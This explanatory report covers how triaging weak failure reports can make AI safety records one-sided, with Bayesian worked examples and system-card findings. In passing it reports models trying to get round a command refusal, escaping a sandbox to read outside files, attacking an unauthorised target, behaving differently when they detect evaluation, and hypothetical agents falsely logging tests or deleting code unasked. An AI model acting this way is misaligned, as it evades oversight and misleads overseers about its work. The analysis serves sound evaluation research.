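# How triage of weak failure reports can make an AI safety record one-sided

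## What a safety record contains and how its evidence is weighed

Companies that develop AI models receive failure reports from users, outside testers and monitoring software, often more than they have time to investigate. For example, a team might receive 1,000 reports a week, have time to read 50, and keep the 50 that describe the most severe harm. This sorting is called triage, as it is in emergency wards. The 50 reports go into the company's safety record, which is the evidence about the model's safety that the company keeps and shows to others. Anyone who later judges the model from that record will do so without the other 950 reports.

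The team has little choice but to drop the minor reports. Each is very weak evidence on its own, but all 950 together may be considerable evidence. If they are the reports that would have distinguished a safe model from an unsafe one, a record without them could look much the same for either, and could favour the model in both cases. Keeping the severe reports may not prevent this, because the amount of harm an event caused doesn't determine how much it should change anyone's assessment of the model.

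### The parts of a record

The most detailed public records are system cards, the long technical reports that developers publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has examples of most kinds of entry.

Much of a safety record consists of test results. In one test, a second AI model refuses the first permission to run a command, and testers check whether the first tries to get round the refusal. GPT-6 Astra never tried, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs. The record also includes red-team results, which come from people or programs that attack the model on purpose. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. User reports are another source of evidence. OpenAI took conversations in which users of earlier models had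 flagged factual errors and checked whether the new model repeated those errors.

Automated monitors also log anomalies in bulk. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the final step of each in a simulation, and had a monitor grade the misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor put 34 tasks at level 3 or above. It put 13.62% of all the tasks, or roughly 7,400, at level 1 or 2, which is more than 200 minor flags for every serious one. The card describes four of the serious cases individually and gives the minor ones as rates. The imagined team's ratio, with 50 reports out of 1,000, is if anything less extreme.

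Incidents are harder to define. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. They define an incident as any event that caused harm or could have, and call the second kind a near miss. They distinguish both from hazards, which are flaws that exist before anything has happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case near the boundary. In one of thousands of trials at an outside tester, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside its sealed environment. Nothing outside the test changed, and Anthropic rated the severity as low but still reported the event.

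The same card mentions that "many minor incidents arise in the evaluation of any frontier model" and that Anthropic aims to report the ones that shed light on the model's behaviour. This is a filter, a written or unwritten rule for which results and reports enter the record, and it may well be a good one. An earlier Anthropic card lists two further sources of entries, informal reports from pilot use and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses.

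A safety record has several kinds of reader. Anthropic brings in outside evaluators under a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, so regulators have an interest in the results. Simula, a research centre, assessed how transparent and verifiable a system card was in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, without testing the models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through new cards section by section for a general audience, most recently in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Others keep their own records, such as the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose monitor collects and classifies news stories about AI. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) considers whether that release counts as an incident or a hazard, given that no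 harm from it had yet come to light. In this report, an auditor is anyone outside the triage team who judges a model from its record.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

An auditor is deciding whether a model is sound, meaning as safe as its developer claims, or unsound. Suppose that before reading the record, the auditor thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound. The prior odds of soundness are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1.

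The first entry is a test that the model passed. What the pass is worth depends on two numbers, how often a sound model passes this test and how often an unsound one does. If the figures are 90% and 60%, a pass is 1.5 times as probable from a sound model, and 1.5 is its likelihood ratio. The new odds, called posterior odds, follow by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 4 × 1.5 = 6

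Odds of 6 to 1 equal a probability of about 86%. A sound model had a 10% chance of failing and an unsound one had a 40% chance, a ratio of one quarter, so a failure would have left the auditor at even odds. The 90% pass rate for sound models is informative only when compared with the pass rate for unsound ones. If unsound models also passed 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the test would provide no evidence of soundness, even if it looked impressive in the record.

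The theory of belief formation that bears most directly on triage is in the economist Olivier Compte's *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023). Compte measures the strength of a signal by this same ratio, inverted if it is below 1. So the pass has a strength of 1.5 in favour of soundness, and the failure has a strength of 4 against it. A signal is weak when its ratio is close to 1.

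When two observations are independent under each hypothesis, their ratios multiply, so many weak signals can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a very hard test has gone well, with a ratio of 10 in favour of soundness, and has raised the auditor's odds that the model is sound from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1. The auditor then investigates 200 of the reports that the triage team left unread, and finds in each case either that the model was at fault or that the user had misunderstood something. Half of such reports turn out to be the model's fault if the model is sound, and 60% do if it is unsound. A confirmed fault therefore has a ratio of 1.2 towards unsoundness and a false alarm has a ratio of 1.25 towards soundness, so neither should change anyone's mind on its own.

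If 120 of the 200 turn out to be faults, though, the combined ratio is 1.2 multiplied by itself 120 times, divided by 1.25 multiplied by itself 80 times, or about 56 in favour of unsoundness. The weak reports then outweigh the strong test, lowering the odds that the model is sound from 40 to 1 to roughly 0.7 to 1, and the probability from 98% to 42%. If all 950 unread reports had the same proportion of faults, the combined ratio would be around 200 million.

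There is some reason to doubt that last figure. If 300 users ran into the same bug after the same update, their reports are near-copies, and the other 299 add almost no evidence to the first. The rates of 50% and 60% are also guesses, and multiplying 950 times compounds any error in them. Many weak signals can outweigh a strong one, but only if the auditor has some idea of how the reports came about.

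Developers do something similar in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that a severe and pervasive hidden misalignment, meaning a tendency in the model to act against its developer's intentions, is "very unlikely". It relies on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, a look at the training processes actually used, and the alignment assessment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining four weaker grades into a stronger one is consistent with multiplication, provided that the four lines do not share a blind spot.

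### Why a rare strong result has a common weak counterpart

The possible results of a test constrain one another. In the first example a pass would take the auditor from 80% to about 86%, and a failure would take the auditor down to 50%. The chance of a pass, averaged over the two hypotheses, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. The average of the two possible destinations, weighted by how probable each is, comes to 80%, exactly where the auditor started. The same holds for any hypothesis S and any result E:

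P(S) = P(S given E) × P(E) + P(S given not-E) × P(not-E)

The expected posterior equals the prior. Yudkowsky (2007) gave this rule its name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and concluded that no plan for gathering evidence can raise one's confidence on average. An auditor who feels certain in advance that a record will be reassuring should already hold whatever view the record would justify.

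The rule constrains the size of the shifts as well as their direction. Return to the very hard test with the ratio of 10. Say that a sound model passes it 10% of the time and an unsound model 1% of the time. Failure then has a probability of 90% from a sound model and 99% from an unsound one, which is a ratio of only 1.1 towards unsoundness. For the auditor who starts at 80%, the two results look like this:

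| Result | Chance of seeing it | Probability of soundness afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8.2% | 97.6% | up 17.6 points |
| Failure | 91.8% | 78.4% | down 1.6 points |

The chances of passing and failing add up to 1 under either hypothesis, so if a pass is rare for both kinds of model, a failure is close to certain for both, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The failures still carry information. Each one offsets the passes by a point and a half, and a filter that drops every result below some threshold of strength would discard the failures and keep the passes.

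Many safety tests follow the opposite pattern, in which passes are common but weak evidence and failures are rare but strong evidence. An auditor who already expects a pass learns little from seeing one. OpenAI planted an unauthorised target beside some very difficult hacking problems to see whether its models would attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and its successor, Astra, in none. Sol's score is good evidence that a model can fail this test, so Astra's clean result has some weight. But OpenAI cautions that zero observed attacks do not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

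A pass is weaker evidence still when the model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers in the same card, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) similarly complains that although Anthropic reported high evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it offered little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

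An auditor needs the missing estimate. In the first example, unsound models passed 60% of the time. If an unsound model recognised the test half the time, and then behaved as a sound one would, its pass rate would rise to 75%. The likelihood ratio for a pass would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, but the entry in the record would be the same.

### Two meanings of "the underlying model is sound"

"Sound" can describe the AI system, meaning that it is safe, or the evaluator's statistical model, meaning that it assigns the right probabilities to what the record would contain under each hypothesis. Both need examining, since a filter can produce a favourable record for an unsafe system, and a wrong statistical model can stop the evaluator from noticing. In this report, "sound" on its own always refers to the AI system.

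Suppose a filter removes so many failure reports that 99% of safe models and 98% of unsafe ones end up with a clean record. An auditor who knows this and is initially 80% confident that a model is safe should be 80.2% confident after seeing a clean record. A second auditor, also starting at 80%, thinks the record is complete and assumes that 90% of safe models but only 30% of unsafe ones would have a clean record. That auditor multiplies the odds by 3 and becomes 92% confident. The extra confidence has no basis, even if the model is safe and every entry in its record is accurate, because the record would have looked nearly the same if the model were unsafe. If safe and unsafe models were equally likely to have clean records, a clean record would be no evidence of safety, even for a safe model.

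Compte makes the same point about ideal reasoners: when the evidence comes out one-sided whichever hypothesis is true, they should keep their priors. The people in Compte's theory read the direction of each signal correctly, but they go wrong because they turn signals into beliefs with a single rule that works well on average and that they can't adjust to the problem at hand. Compte contrasts this with earlier work in which people start from a mistaken or incomplete model of their surroundings. The theory is about individuals and their superstitions, such as the belief among maternity nurses that a full moon brings on births. Applying it to AI developers and their auditors is an inference that depends on whether triage discards evidence in the way Compte's reasoners do.

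## How dropping weak evidence leaves only one side

Suppose a team reviews a model's results on 100 very hard safety tests. A sound model passes 10% of such tests and an unsound one passes 2%, so each pass is strong evidence that the model is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 5. A sound model fails 90% of the tests and an unsound one fails 98%, so each failure is weak evidence that the model is unsound, with a ratio of about 1.09.

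An unsound model will typically produce 2 confirmations and 98 failures. The two confirmations favour soundness by 5 × 5, or 25 to 1. The 98 failures favour unsoundness by (0.98/0.90)^98, or about 4,200 to 1. The full record therefore favours unsoundness by about 168 to 1. A sound model will typically produce 10 confirmations and 90 failures, and its full record favours soundness by about 4,600 to 1. Results vary by chance, but the full record favours the correct conclusion for 98% of unsound models and 94% of sound ones.

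Now suppose the team's filter drops everything with a strength below 1.5. No failure survives.

| | Unsound model (2 confirmations, 98 failures) | Sound model (10 confirmations, 90 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 168 to 1 for unsound | 4,600 to 1 for sound |
| Filtered record, taken at face value | 25 to 1 for sound | 9.8 million to 1 for sound |

A reader who starts at even odds should put the probability of soundness at 0.6% after seeing the unsound model's full record, but will put it at 96% after seeing only the two confirmations. About 13% of unsound models would fail all 100 tests and have an empty record, and the other 87% would have a record containing only confirmations.

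Readers mistakenly take the record as complete. They could avoid this if they knew the total number of tests run and reports received.

### A reasoner with a short ladder

In Compte's theory, the same person drops the weak evidence and draws the conclusion. This person receives a long series of independent signals and must then choose between two hypotheses. The hypotheses can be about anything, and "sound" and "unsound" are labels used here to apply the theory to AI.

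The person first discards every signal whose strength is below 1 + β. If β is 0, no signals are discarded, and if β is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5, as in the example above. The person then takes in only the direction of each remaining signal, keeping a mental counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one for each signal in favour of soundness and down by one for each signal against it. The counter stays between −K and K, so once it reaches K, further evidence for soundness makes no difference. With K = 2 the counter has five possible values, which might correspond to being convinced that the model is unsound, leaning that way, being undecided, leaning towards soundness and being convinced of it.

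When the time comes to decide, the person turns the counter's position, s, into a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × d^s

The person gives each step of the counter a weight, d. If d is 3, a counter at +2 multiplies the odds of soundness by 9, and a counter at −1 divides them by 3. If d is 1, the person ignores the counter and keeps the prior. The person then takes whichever action has the higher expected payoff. For example, if releasing an unsound model is three times as bad as holding back a sound one, the person should release only when the odds of soundness are better than 3 to 1.

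The person can adjust β and d, but has to use the same values for every problem. Compte doesn't model how people arrive at good values, but suggests evolution or trial and error.

In a safety record, the triage team's filter corresponds most closely to β, and an auditor's overall impression of the model to the counter. The auditor may never have spoken to the triage team. If so, the auditor is in a worse position than the theory's reasoner, who at least chose the threshold.

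### Regular and irregular problems

Whether the counter can be trusted depends on p11, the share of surviving signals that favour soundness when the model is sound, and p22, the share that favour unsoundness when the model is unsound. Compte calls a problem regular if both are above one half and irregular otherwise. In a regular problem the counter drifts towards the truth whichever hypothesis is true, while in an irregular one it usually drifts the same way in both cases.

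Take a ladder with K = 2 and an irregular problem in which p11 is 0.8 and p22 is 0.4. If the model is sound, 80% of the counter's attempted moves are upwards. If it is unsound, 60% still are. In the long run the counter must cross the gap between two neighbouring rungs as often going up as going down. For a sound model this means that it spends four times as long on each rung as on the one below (0.8/0.2), and for an unsound model 1.5 times as long (0.6/0.4). Those factors determine the whole distribution:

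| Position of the counter | Share of time if sound | Share of time if unsound |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 75.1% | 38.4% |
| +1 | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 17.1% |
| −1 | 1.2% | 11.4% |
| −2 | 0.3% | 7.6% |

The counter favours soundness 94% of the time if the model is sound and 64% of the time if it is not. A person with d = 3 who finds the counter at +2 multiplies the odds of soundness by 9, although that position is only about twice as common for sound models as for unsound ones. At +1 the person multiplies the odds by 3, although the counter is more likely to end there if the model is unsound. In a problem like this, the person would do better to set d to 1 and ignore the counter, but would then lose its benefits in every regular problem.

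A longer ladder doesn't necessarily help. With seven rungs instead of five, the counter would favour soundness 98% of the time when the model is sound and 75% of the time when it is unsound. Compte finds the same when simulating people's decisions. Extra rungs slightly improve decisions in most regular problems but make them considerably worse in some irregular ones.

A problem can be irregular even before any evidence is filtered. In one of Compte's examples, a coin lands tails 70% of the time. If the alternative hypothesis is that it lands tails 30% of the time, most tosses point to the truth. But if the alternative is 80%, every tail is evidence for the alternative, so a person who counts the tosses for and against will see more evidence for the wrong hypothesis than for the right one. The earlier test, which 90% of sound models and 60% of unsound ones pass, has the same structure, because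 most results from an unsound model are evidence that it is sound.

The 100-item example is irregular both with and without the filter. With the threshold at 1.5, every surviving entry is a confirmation, so p11 is 1 and p22 is 0. Without the threshold, 90% of a sound model's results are failures, and a five-rung counter that moved one step per result would favour unsoundness about 99% of the time for a sound model. An auditor who simply counts entries on each side would therefore still go wrong after restoring the dropped failures. To get the right answer from the full record, the auditor must weigh a confirmation about 19 times as heavily as a failure, which is the ratio of their weights on the logarithmic scale on which evidence adds up.

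### Why people would still drop weak evidence

A weak signal moves the counter in a nearly random direction, and the weakest signals are split about equally between the two directions. If a fraction x of all signals is dropped from each side, a side that had a share p of the signals now has a share (p − x)/(1 − 2x). The side that started with more than half therefore ends up with a larger share.

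The table compares the irregular problem above with a regular one in which p22 is 0.6. It shows each problem before and after the person drops the weakest tenth of the signals, half from each direction.

| Problem | Counter favours soundness, if sound | Counter favours unsoundness, if unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, everything kept | 94% | 64% |
| Regular, weakest tenth dropped | 96% | 66% |
| Irregular, everything kept | 94% | 19% |
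| Irregular, weakest tenth dropped | 96% | 17% |

These numbers illustrate Compte's Proposition 3. Dropping the weakest signals makes the difference between one rung and the next more informative, but in most problems it also makes the ladder more lopsided. In a regular problem, the counter is still right more often under both hypotheses. Proposition 5 shows more generally that, in every regular problem, dropping a little weak evidence improves decisions under any rule in which a higher counter never lowers the belief in soundness. A person who mostly meets regular problems therefore has good reason to drop weak evidence as a policy.

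Proposition 5 covers only a small rise in the threshold from zero. Compte follows two problems as the threshold goes from 1 to 2. In the first, the evidence is similarly strong on both sides, and decisions keep improving. In the second, one side has mostly weak evidence. A slight filter helps there too, but at a threshold of 2 that side has no evidence left, p22 has fallen to 0, and the person's decisions are as bad as they can be. A safety team that found that a light filter worked could not assume that a heavy one would.

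The imagined team has time to read only 50 of the 1,000 reports, so it has to choose among them. Fatollahi (2022), in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*, argues that people with limited resources should investigate a piece of evidence only in proportion to how much it could change their views. Someone who is 90% confident that a model is sound would drop to 89.2% after one of the weak failures and rise to 97.8% after one of the strong confirmations. If each takes an hour to check, the confirmation is the better use of the time.

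Fatollahi also argues that discounting weak evidence does little damage in the long run. This conflicts less with Compte than it seems to, because Fatollahi uses "discounting" to mean setting evidence aside, not necessarily forgetting it, and adds that the practice can become more worrying when combined with forgetting. A triage team in effect forgets a report if it closes the report and never counts it.

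The advice to drop weak evidence has an exception for people who know p11 and p22 and can weigh each rung correctly. Suppose 95% of the evidence favours soundness if the model is sound, and 90% does if it is unsound. The counter will be on the top rung 94.7% of the time for a sound model and 88.9% for an unsound one, a ratio of 1.066. Dropping the weakest 8% of the signals, half from each direction, changes these figures to 98.9% and 93.0% and lowers the ratio to 1.063. Someone who needs a ratio of at least 1.065 to act could act on the top rung before, but now can't act on any rung. The weak signals were useful because they moved the counter off the top rung more often when the model was unsound. Compte proves in Proposition 4 that such cases exist, but they are rare for an informed reasoner, who usually benefits from dropping weak evidence.

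### Earlier work on limited memory

The mathematics of the ladder goes back to Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*. They considered a system that has to tell two hypotheses apart but can store only one of m values, which it updates after each observation. They proved that the lowest error rate it can approach in the long run depends only on the prior probabilities, on m, and on R, the largest likelihood ratio that an observation can have divided by the smallest. When the two hypotheses start out equally likely, their formula reduces to:

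lowest error rate = 1 / (1 + R^((m − 1)/2))

In the 100-item example, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of soundness and a failure has a ratio of 0.92, so R, the first divided by the second, is about 5.4. A system that can store only one of five values at a time, but can run as many tests as it needs, could get its error rate down to about 3%.

Five rungs are therefore enough, in principle, for the same problem in which simple counting fails, but somebody has to design the memory for that problem. Hellman and Cover's near-optimal rules leave some of the moves to chance. Compte explains that a designer can offset the imbalance between frequent weak signals and rare strong ones by making the counter more or less likely to leave the ends of the ladder. This requires knowing how common each signal is under each hypothesis, which Compte's reasoners don't know. The one-sidedness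 comes from using a fixed rule on a problem it doesn't fit, and limited memory is only the reason for having a simple rule. If the comparison with triage holds, a team with a single threshold for every kind of report has the same difficulty, however much storage it has.

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, applied the same kind of memory to a person who must choose between two actions after seeing a series of signals that may end at any moment. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe Wilson's finding that, if the series is likely to be long, the best memory ignores all but the strongest kind of signal for each hypothesis and very rarely leaves either end of the ladder after reaching it. As a result, people who have seen the same evidence can keep disagreeing. If the early signals are misleading, a person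 who started one rung closer to the wrong end may get stuck there while the other recovers.

Wilson's memory is the best one for a particular problem, but Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Belief Formation*, assumed that people use one memory for many problems, and looked for changes that would improve it. Ignoring sufficiently weak signals improved every simple memory that they considered, as long as the memory was of some use to begin with. In one of their examples, a person has three states of mind (one for each hypothesis and one for being undecided) and receives signals of varying strength, three quarters of which point the right way. After many signals, the person is in the correct state with a probability of 9/13, or 69%. If the person ignores every signal with a strength below 2, which is a third of them, the probability rises to 25/31, or 81%. A very high threshold is also a mistake,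 because someone who receives only a few signals may never see one strong enough to leave the undecided state.

They also describe how the same policy misleads people. A man they call Robert believes that he has extrasensory perception because he once thought of his mother and she called immediately afterwards. That coincidence is fairly strong evidence for his belief. Each call that came when he had not been thinking of her was weak evidence against it, which he ignored. If problems like Robert's are a small part of what people face, the threshold that works best overall will hardly reflect them, and he will go on ignoring the weak evidence. Receiving more signals makes matters worse, because he keeps noticing the coincidences.

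Compte and Postlewaite distinguish dropping weak evidence from confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. Confirmation bias can entrench any belief, whereas dropping weak evidence entrenches only the belief that the strong evidence supports, and can do so even in someone who began with no opinion. A safety record can therefore be biased in the model's favour even if the team has no wish to make the model look good.

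*Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* (Jehiel and Steiner, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from a different limit on memory. In its model, a person can remember only one signal at a time and has to choose between acting on it and discarding it for a new one. In one example, the person wants to know how common flight accidents are. An accident is far more informative than an uneventful flight, so the person does best to discard uneventful flights more readily, and ends up giving accidents more weight than their frequency justifies.

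### The full moon on a maternity ward

In the main worked example, Compte puts numbers on the nurses' belief about the full moon. The ward averages 10 births a day and has enough staff for 12. The moon counts as full on 3 days out of 30. One hypothesis is that births are 20% more common on those days, and the other is that the moon has no effect. The staff notice only whether the moon is full and how many births there are beyond 12.

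The strongest evidence against an effect is a full moon on a day without an overload, with a strength of only 1.31. A busy day without a full moon is also evidence against it, with a strength between 1.06 for 13 births and 1.22 for 20. A busy day with a full moon is evidence for the effect, and it is stronger, at 1.41 for 13 births, 1.96 for 15 and 4.42 for 20. A day with neither a full moon nor an overload favours the effect very slightly, at 1.02.

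If the staff ignore anything weaker than, say, 1.35, only the busy full-moon days are left. On these assumptions, there would be about 8 such days a year if the moon has no effect and about 14 if it does. The staff could in principle tell the hypotheses apart by comparing those rates. But if they count each busy full moon as more evidence for the effect, they will end up believing in it whether or not it exists.

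Lowering the threshold would not fix the problem. At 1.25, full-moon days without an overload count again, and there are about 29 of them a year if the moon has no effect and 22 if it does. Either way, they outnumber the busy full-moon days, so the staff would now reject the effect whether or not it was real. Compte makes this point in a footnote. It matters to anyone trying to repair a record by adjusting its threshold, because moving the threshold from 1.25 to 1.35 reverses the conclusion even when the facts are the same.

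The staff also treat every day with 12 births or fewer as the same observation. If they recorded the exact number, a full-moon day with only 5 births would count against the effect with a strength of about 2.6 and survive the filter. Compte suggests that people may not look at the moon on a quiet night, because there is nothing to explain. Quiet full-moon nights and quiet ordinary nights then merge into one nearly uninformative category. A log that has an entry only when something goes wrong has the same defect.

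The same pattern can appear outside wards. Suppose a circumstance and an event each occur 1% of the time, and the question is whether the circumstance makes the event three times as likely. By Compte's formulas, seeing the two together has a strength of 2.9 in favour of a link. No other combination has a strength above 1.02, so almost any filter would keep only the cases where both occur. An engineer who suspected that a rare kind of prompt triggered a rare kind of failure could become convinced of it this way even if it were false, and the mistake would then count against the AI model.

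### How well the theory fits a safety record

The theory has not been tested on organisations. Compte's results are proofs and simulations, and the maternity ward is an illustration with assumed figures. The arithmetic of the 100-item example needs less support, because it requires only a filter that removes weak evidence, a problem in which one side's evidence is mostly weak, and a reader who takes the remaining evidence at face value. Triage may not meet the first condition, since teams generally sort reports by severity rather than by strength of evidence.

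Experimental evidence also counts against the idea that individuals ignore weak signals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people single signals of 16 different strengths. People reacted too much to signals with a ratio below about 1.5 and too little to those above about 2, and they treated the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. The paper's fitted curve implies that a person would treat a weak failure in the example as having a ratio of 1.14 instead of 1.09, and a strong confirmation as having one of 3.5 instead of 5.

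In a further treatment that varied the number of signals, people reacted too little to quantity. This finding is closer to what the theory requires, because the case against the unsound model depends on there being 98 failures. Still, the experiment showed people each signal and asked for a response, whereas a triage team may close a report without considering what it implies. For AI developers, the threshold depends on procedure and workload and may have little to do with individual psychology.

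The assumption that signals are independent is harder to defend, because reports can be near-copies of one another. In the example, it takes 38 independent failures to outweigh the two confirmations. If the 98 failures amounted to only 10 independent observations, the full record would favour soundness by about 11 to 1, and the filter would have done much less damage.

Real questions about safety also have more than two possible answers, and with three hypotheses, one can go unsupported even if nobody drops any evidence. Compte considers a person who sees runs of six coin tosses and wants to know whether each toss tends to repeat the last, tends to reverse it, or is independent of it. Every run fits one of the first two hypotheses better than it fits independence, so a person who credits each run to the best-fitting hypothesis will never find evidence that the tosses are independent. Leung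 (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, finds that when there are many possibilities relative to a person's memory, it can be best to ignore some of them. Those most likely to be ignored seemed improbable at the start or have only weak evidence behind them. An auditor choosing between "safe", "unsafe" and several kinds of partly safe might therefore overlook some of these hypotheses entirely, as well as dropping individual reports.

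The analysis assumes a long run of signals, but a short run can come close to the same result. With five rungs and only 10 surviving signals, the chance that the counter is at or above any given rung is within 4 percentage points of its long-run value. Most safety records have more than 10 entries. In irregular problems, going from 10 signals to an unlimited number can make decisions worse, so a longer record does not guarantee better decisions.

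Unlike a developer, nobody in the theory has an interest in the outcome. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) adds someone who does have an interest, a sender who knows the truth and faces a receiver with limited memory. The sender can decide whether to generate another signal but can't invent or hide one. A developer that runs its own triage has more freedom, since it also decides which results outsiders see.

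In standard decision theory, the stakes should affect what a person does but not what the person believes. In Compte's model they can affect beliefs too, because the reasoner must use the same d for regular and irregular problems. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the losses from irregular problems outweigh the gains from regular ones, and the reasoner does better with a lower d, which keeps beliefs closer to the prior. An auditor deciding about a model whose failure could be catastrophic would therefore have a reason to give a favourable record less weight.

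## Why severity is a poor guide to evidence, and which way the record leans

A team that triages by severity filters only failures. A passed test harms nobody, so it has no severity to rate and enters the record without going through the team's queue. The filter in Compte's theory, by contrast, drops weak signals whichever hypothesis they favour. A severity filter can therefore make a record one-sided even if all passes and failures are equally strong evidence.

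Suppose a sound model gets 60% of a set of tasks right and an unsound model gets 40% right. A success is then evidence of soundness with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a failure is equally strong evidence of unsoundness. Each model attempts 100 tasks. The team records every success but only the most severe 5% of the failures, because that is all it has time to read.

| | Unsound model (40 successes, 60 failures) | Sound model (60 successes, 40 failures) |
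|---|---|---|
| Full record | 3,300 to 1 for unsound | 3,300 to 1 for sound |
| After a strength filter with a threshold of 1.4 | 3,300 to 1 for unsound | 3,300 to 1 for sound |
| After a strength filter with a threshold of 1.6 | Empty | Empty |
| After the severity filter, taken at face value | 3.3 million to 1 for sound | 16 billion to 1 for sound |

The strength filter keeps everything or nothing here, so it never favours one side. The severity filter makes the unsound model look sound once it drops more than a third of the failures, because the 40 successes then outnumber the remaining failures.

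These figures assume that a severe failure is no stronger as evidence than a minor one. If severe failures were much stronger evidence, the few that survived triage could make up for the failures that were left out. But each of the three in the unsound model's record would need a likelihood ratio of more than 220 to outweigh the 40 successes, and a failure can do a great deal of harm without being evidence that strong.

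### Harm and evidence

An event's severity is how much harm it did or could have done. It can be high when the event is weak evidence, and vice versa.

| | Weak evidence about the model | Strong evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity | A chatbot gets the date of a minor battle wrong | A coding agent writes in its log that it ran the tests, when it never ran them |
| High severity | A user plans an attack with facts that almost any model would supply | A coding agent deletes a company's code without being asked |

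The false log entry may harm nobody. But if an unsound agent makes such an entry in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and a sound agent in 1 of every 50,000, the entry is 50 times as likely if the agent is unsound. An auditor who was 80% confident that the agent was sound should lower that confidence to about 7%.

Both high-severity examples resemble cases that Wei and Heim list. In one, a general-purpose AI helped someone plan an attack with explosives. If the model supplied only what the person could have found in a library, the case is weak evidence about whether the model was sound, because a sound model would have answered in much the same way. If the model gave instructions that its developer had trained it to refuse, the same attack would be strong evidence that it was not. A triage team can't use the number of casualties to tell which of these happened.

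Severity also depends on whether a team counts harm that happened or harm that could have happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied eight criteria to ten incidents to see which incidents they would catch. In one, a platform for AI agents exposed its database. The actual harm was 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the flaw. Only a separate criterion for near misses caught the incident.

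Another of their cases was the sexual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern scores 4 or 5, so a team that rated reports one at a time could drop all of them. As evidence, though, the first few hundred images would show that the model would make them, and the next million would mostly show how many people had asked.

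Even experts disagree about severity. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was tiny, but if triage teams do no better, some reports will get through a severity filter by luck.

Reports can be sorted by evidence. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* describes a method for ranking possible side effects of medicines. It takes into account several factors that don't measure harm: how complete and recent the reports are, how many parts of the world they come from, whether they include a narrative, and whether the drug and the symptom appear together more often than expected.

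### When a record leans against the model

There is a serious objection to applying Compte's theory to safety. In the 100-item example, the strong evidence favoured the model, but in many safety tests the failures are the strong evidence. A filter that dropped weak evidence from those tests would keep the failures and lose the passes, which would make the record too harsh.

Suppose a sound model fails 1 trial in 1,000 and an unsound one fails 1 in 100. A failure then favours unsoundness by a likelihood ratio of 10, while a pass favours soundness by only 1.009. If triage keeps only results with a ratio of at least 1.5, it keeps every failure and discards every pass. About 63% of sound models will fail at least once in 1,000 trials. If a sound model fails exactly once, its record will favour unsoundness by 10 to 1, although the 999 discarded passes favour soundness by about 8,400 to 1.

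Some collections contain only failures. MIT's tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, where members of the public submit alleged incidents but not the occasions on which a chatbot behaved well. Someone who counted the entries would find evidence against every popular model, and probably the most against whichever had the most users. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using reporting rates to estimate how common a side effect is.

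The objection is weaker when a record groups its passes together, as system cards usually do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the worth of a whole test in which nothing went wrong. The test has 520 prompts, the size of a popular set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and the sound model is assumed to fail half as often as the unsound one. Converted into likelihood ratios, some of the results are:

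| Failure rate of the unsound model | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 for sound | 6.8 for sound |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 for sound | 1.5 for unsound |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 for sound | 1.9 for unsound |

Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are common, and weaker when they are rare, with the switch at a rate of about 1 in 750. In the first row, however, an unsound model would be expected to fail about five times, so a single failure also favours soundness, though less strongly than a clean result does. The objection still holds for the rare, catastrophic failures that people worry about most.

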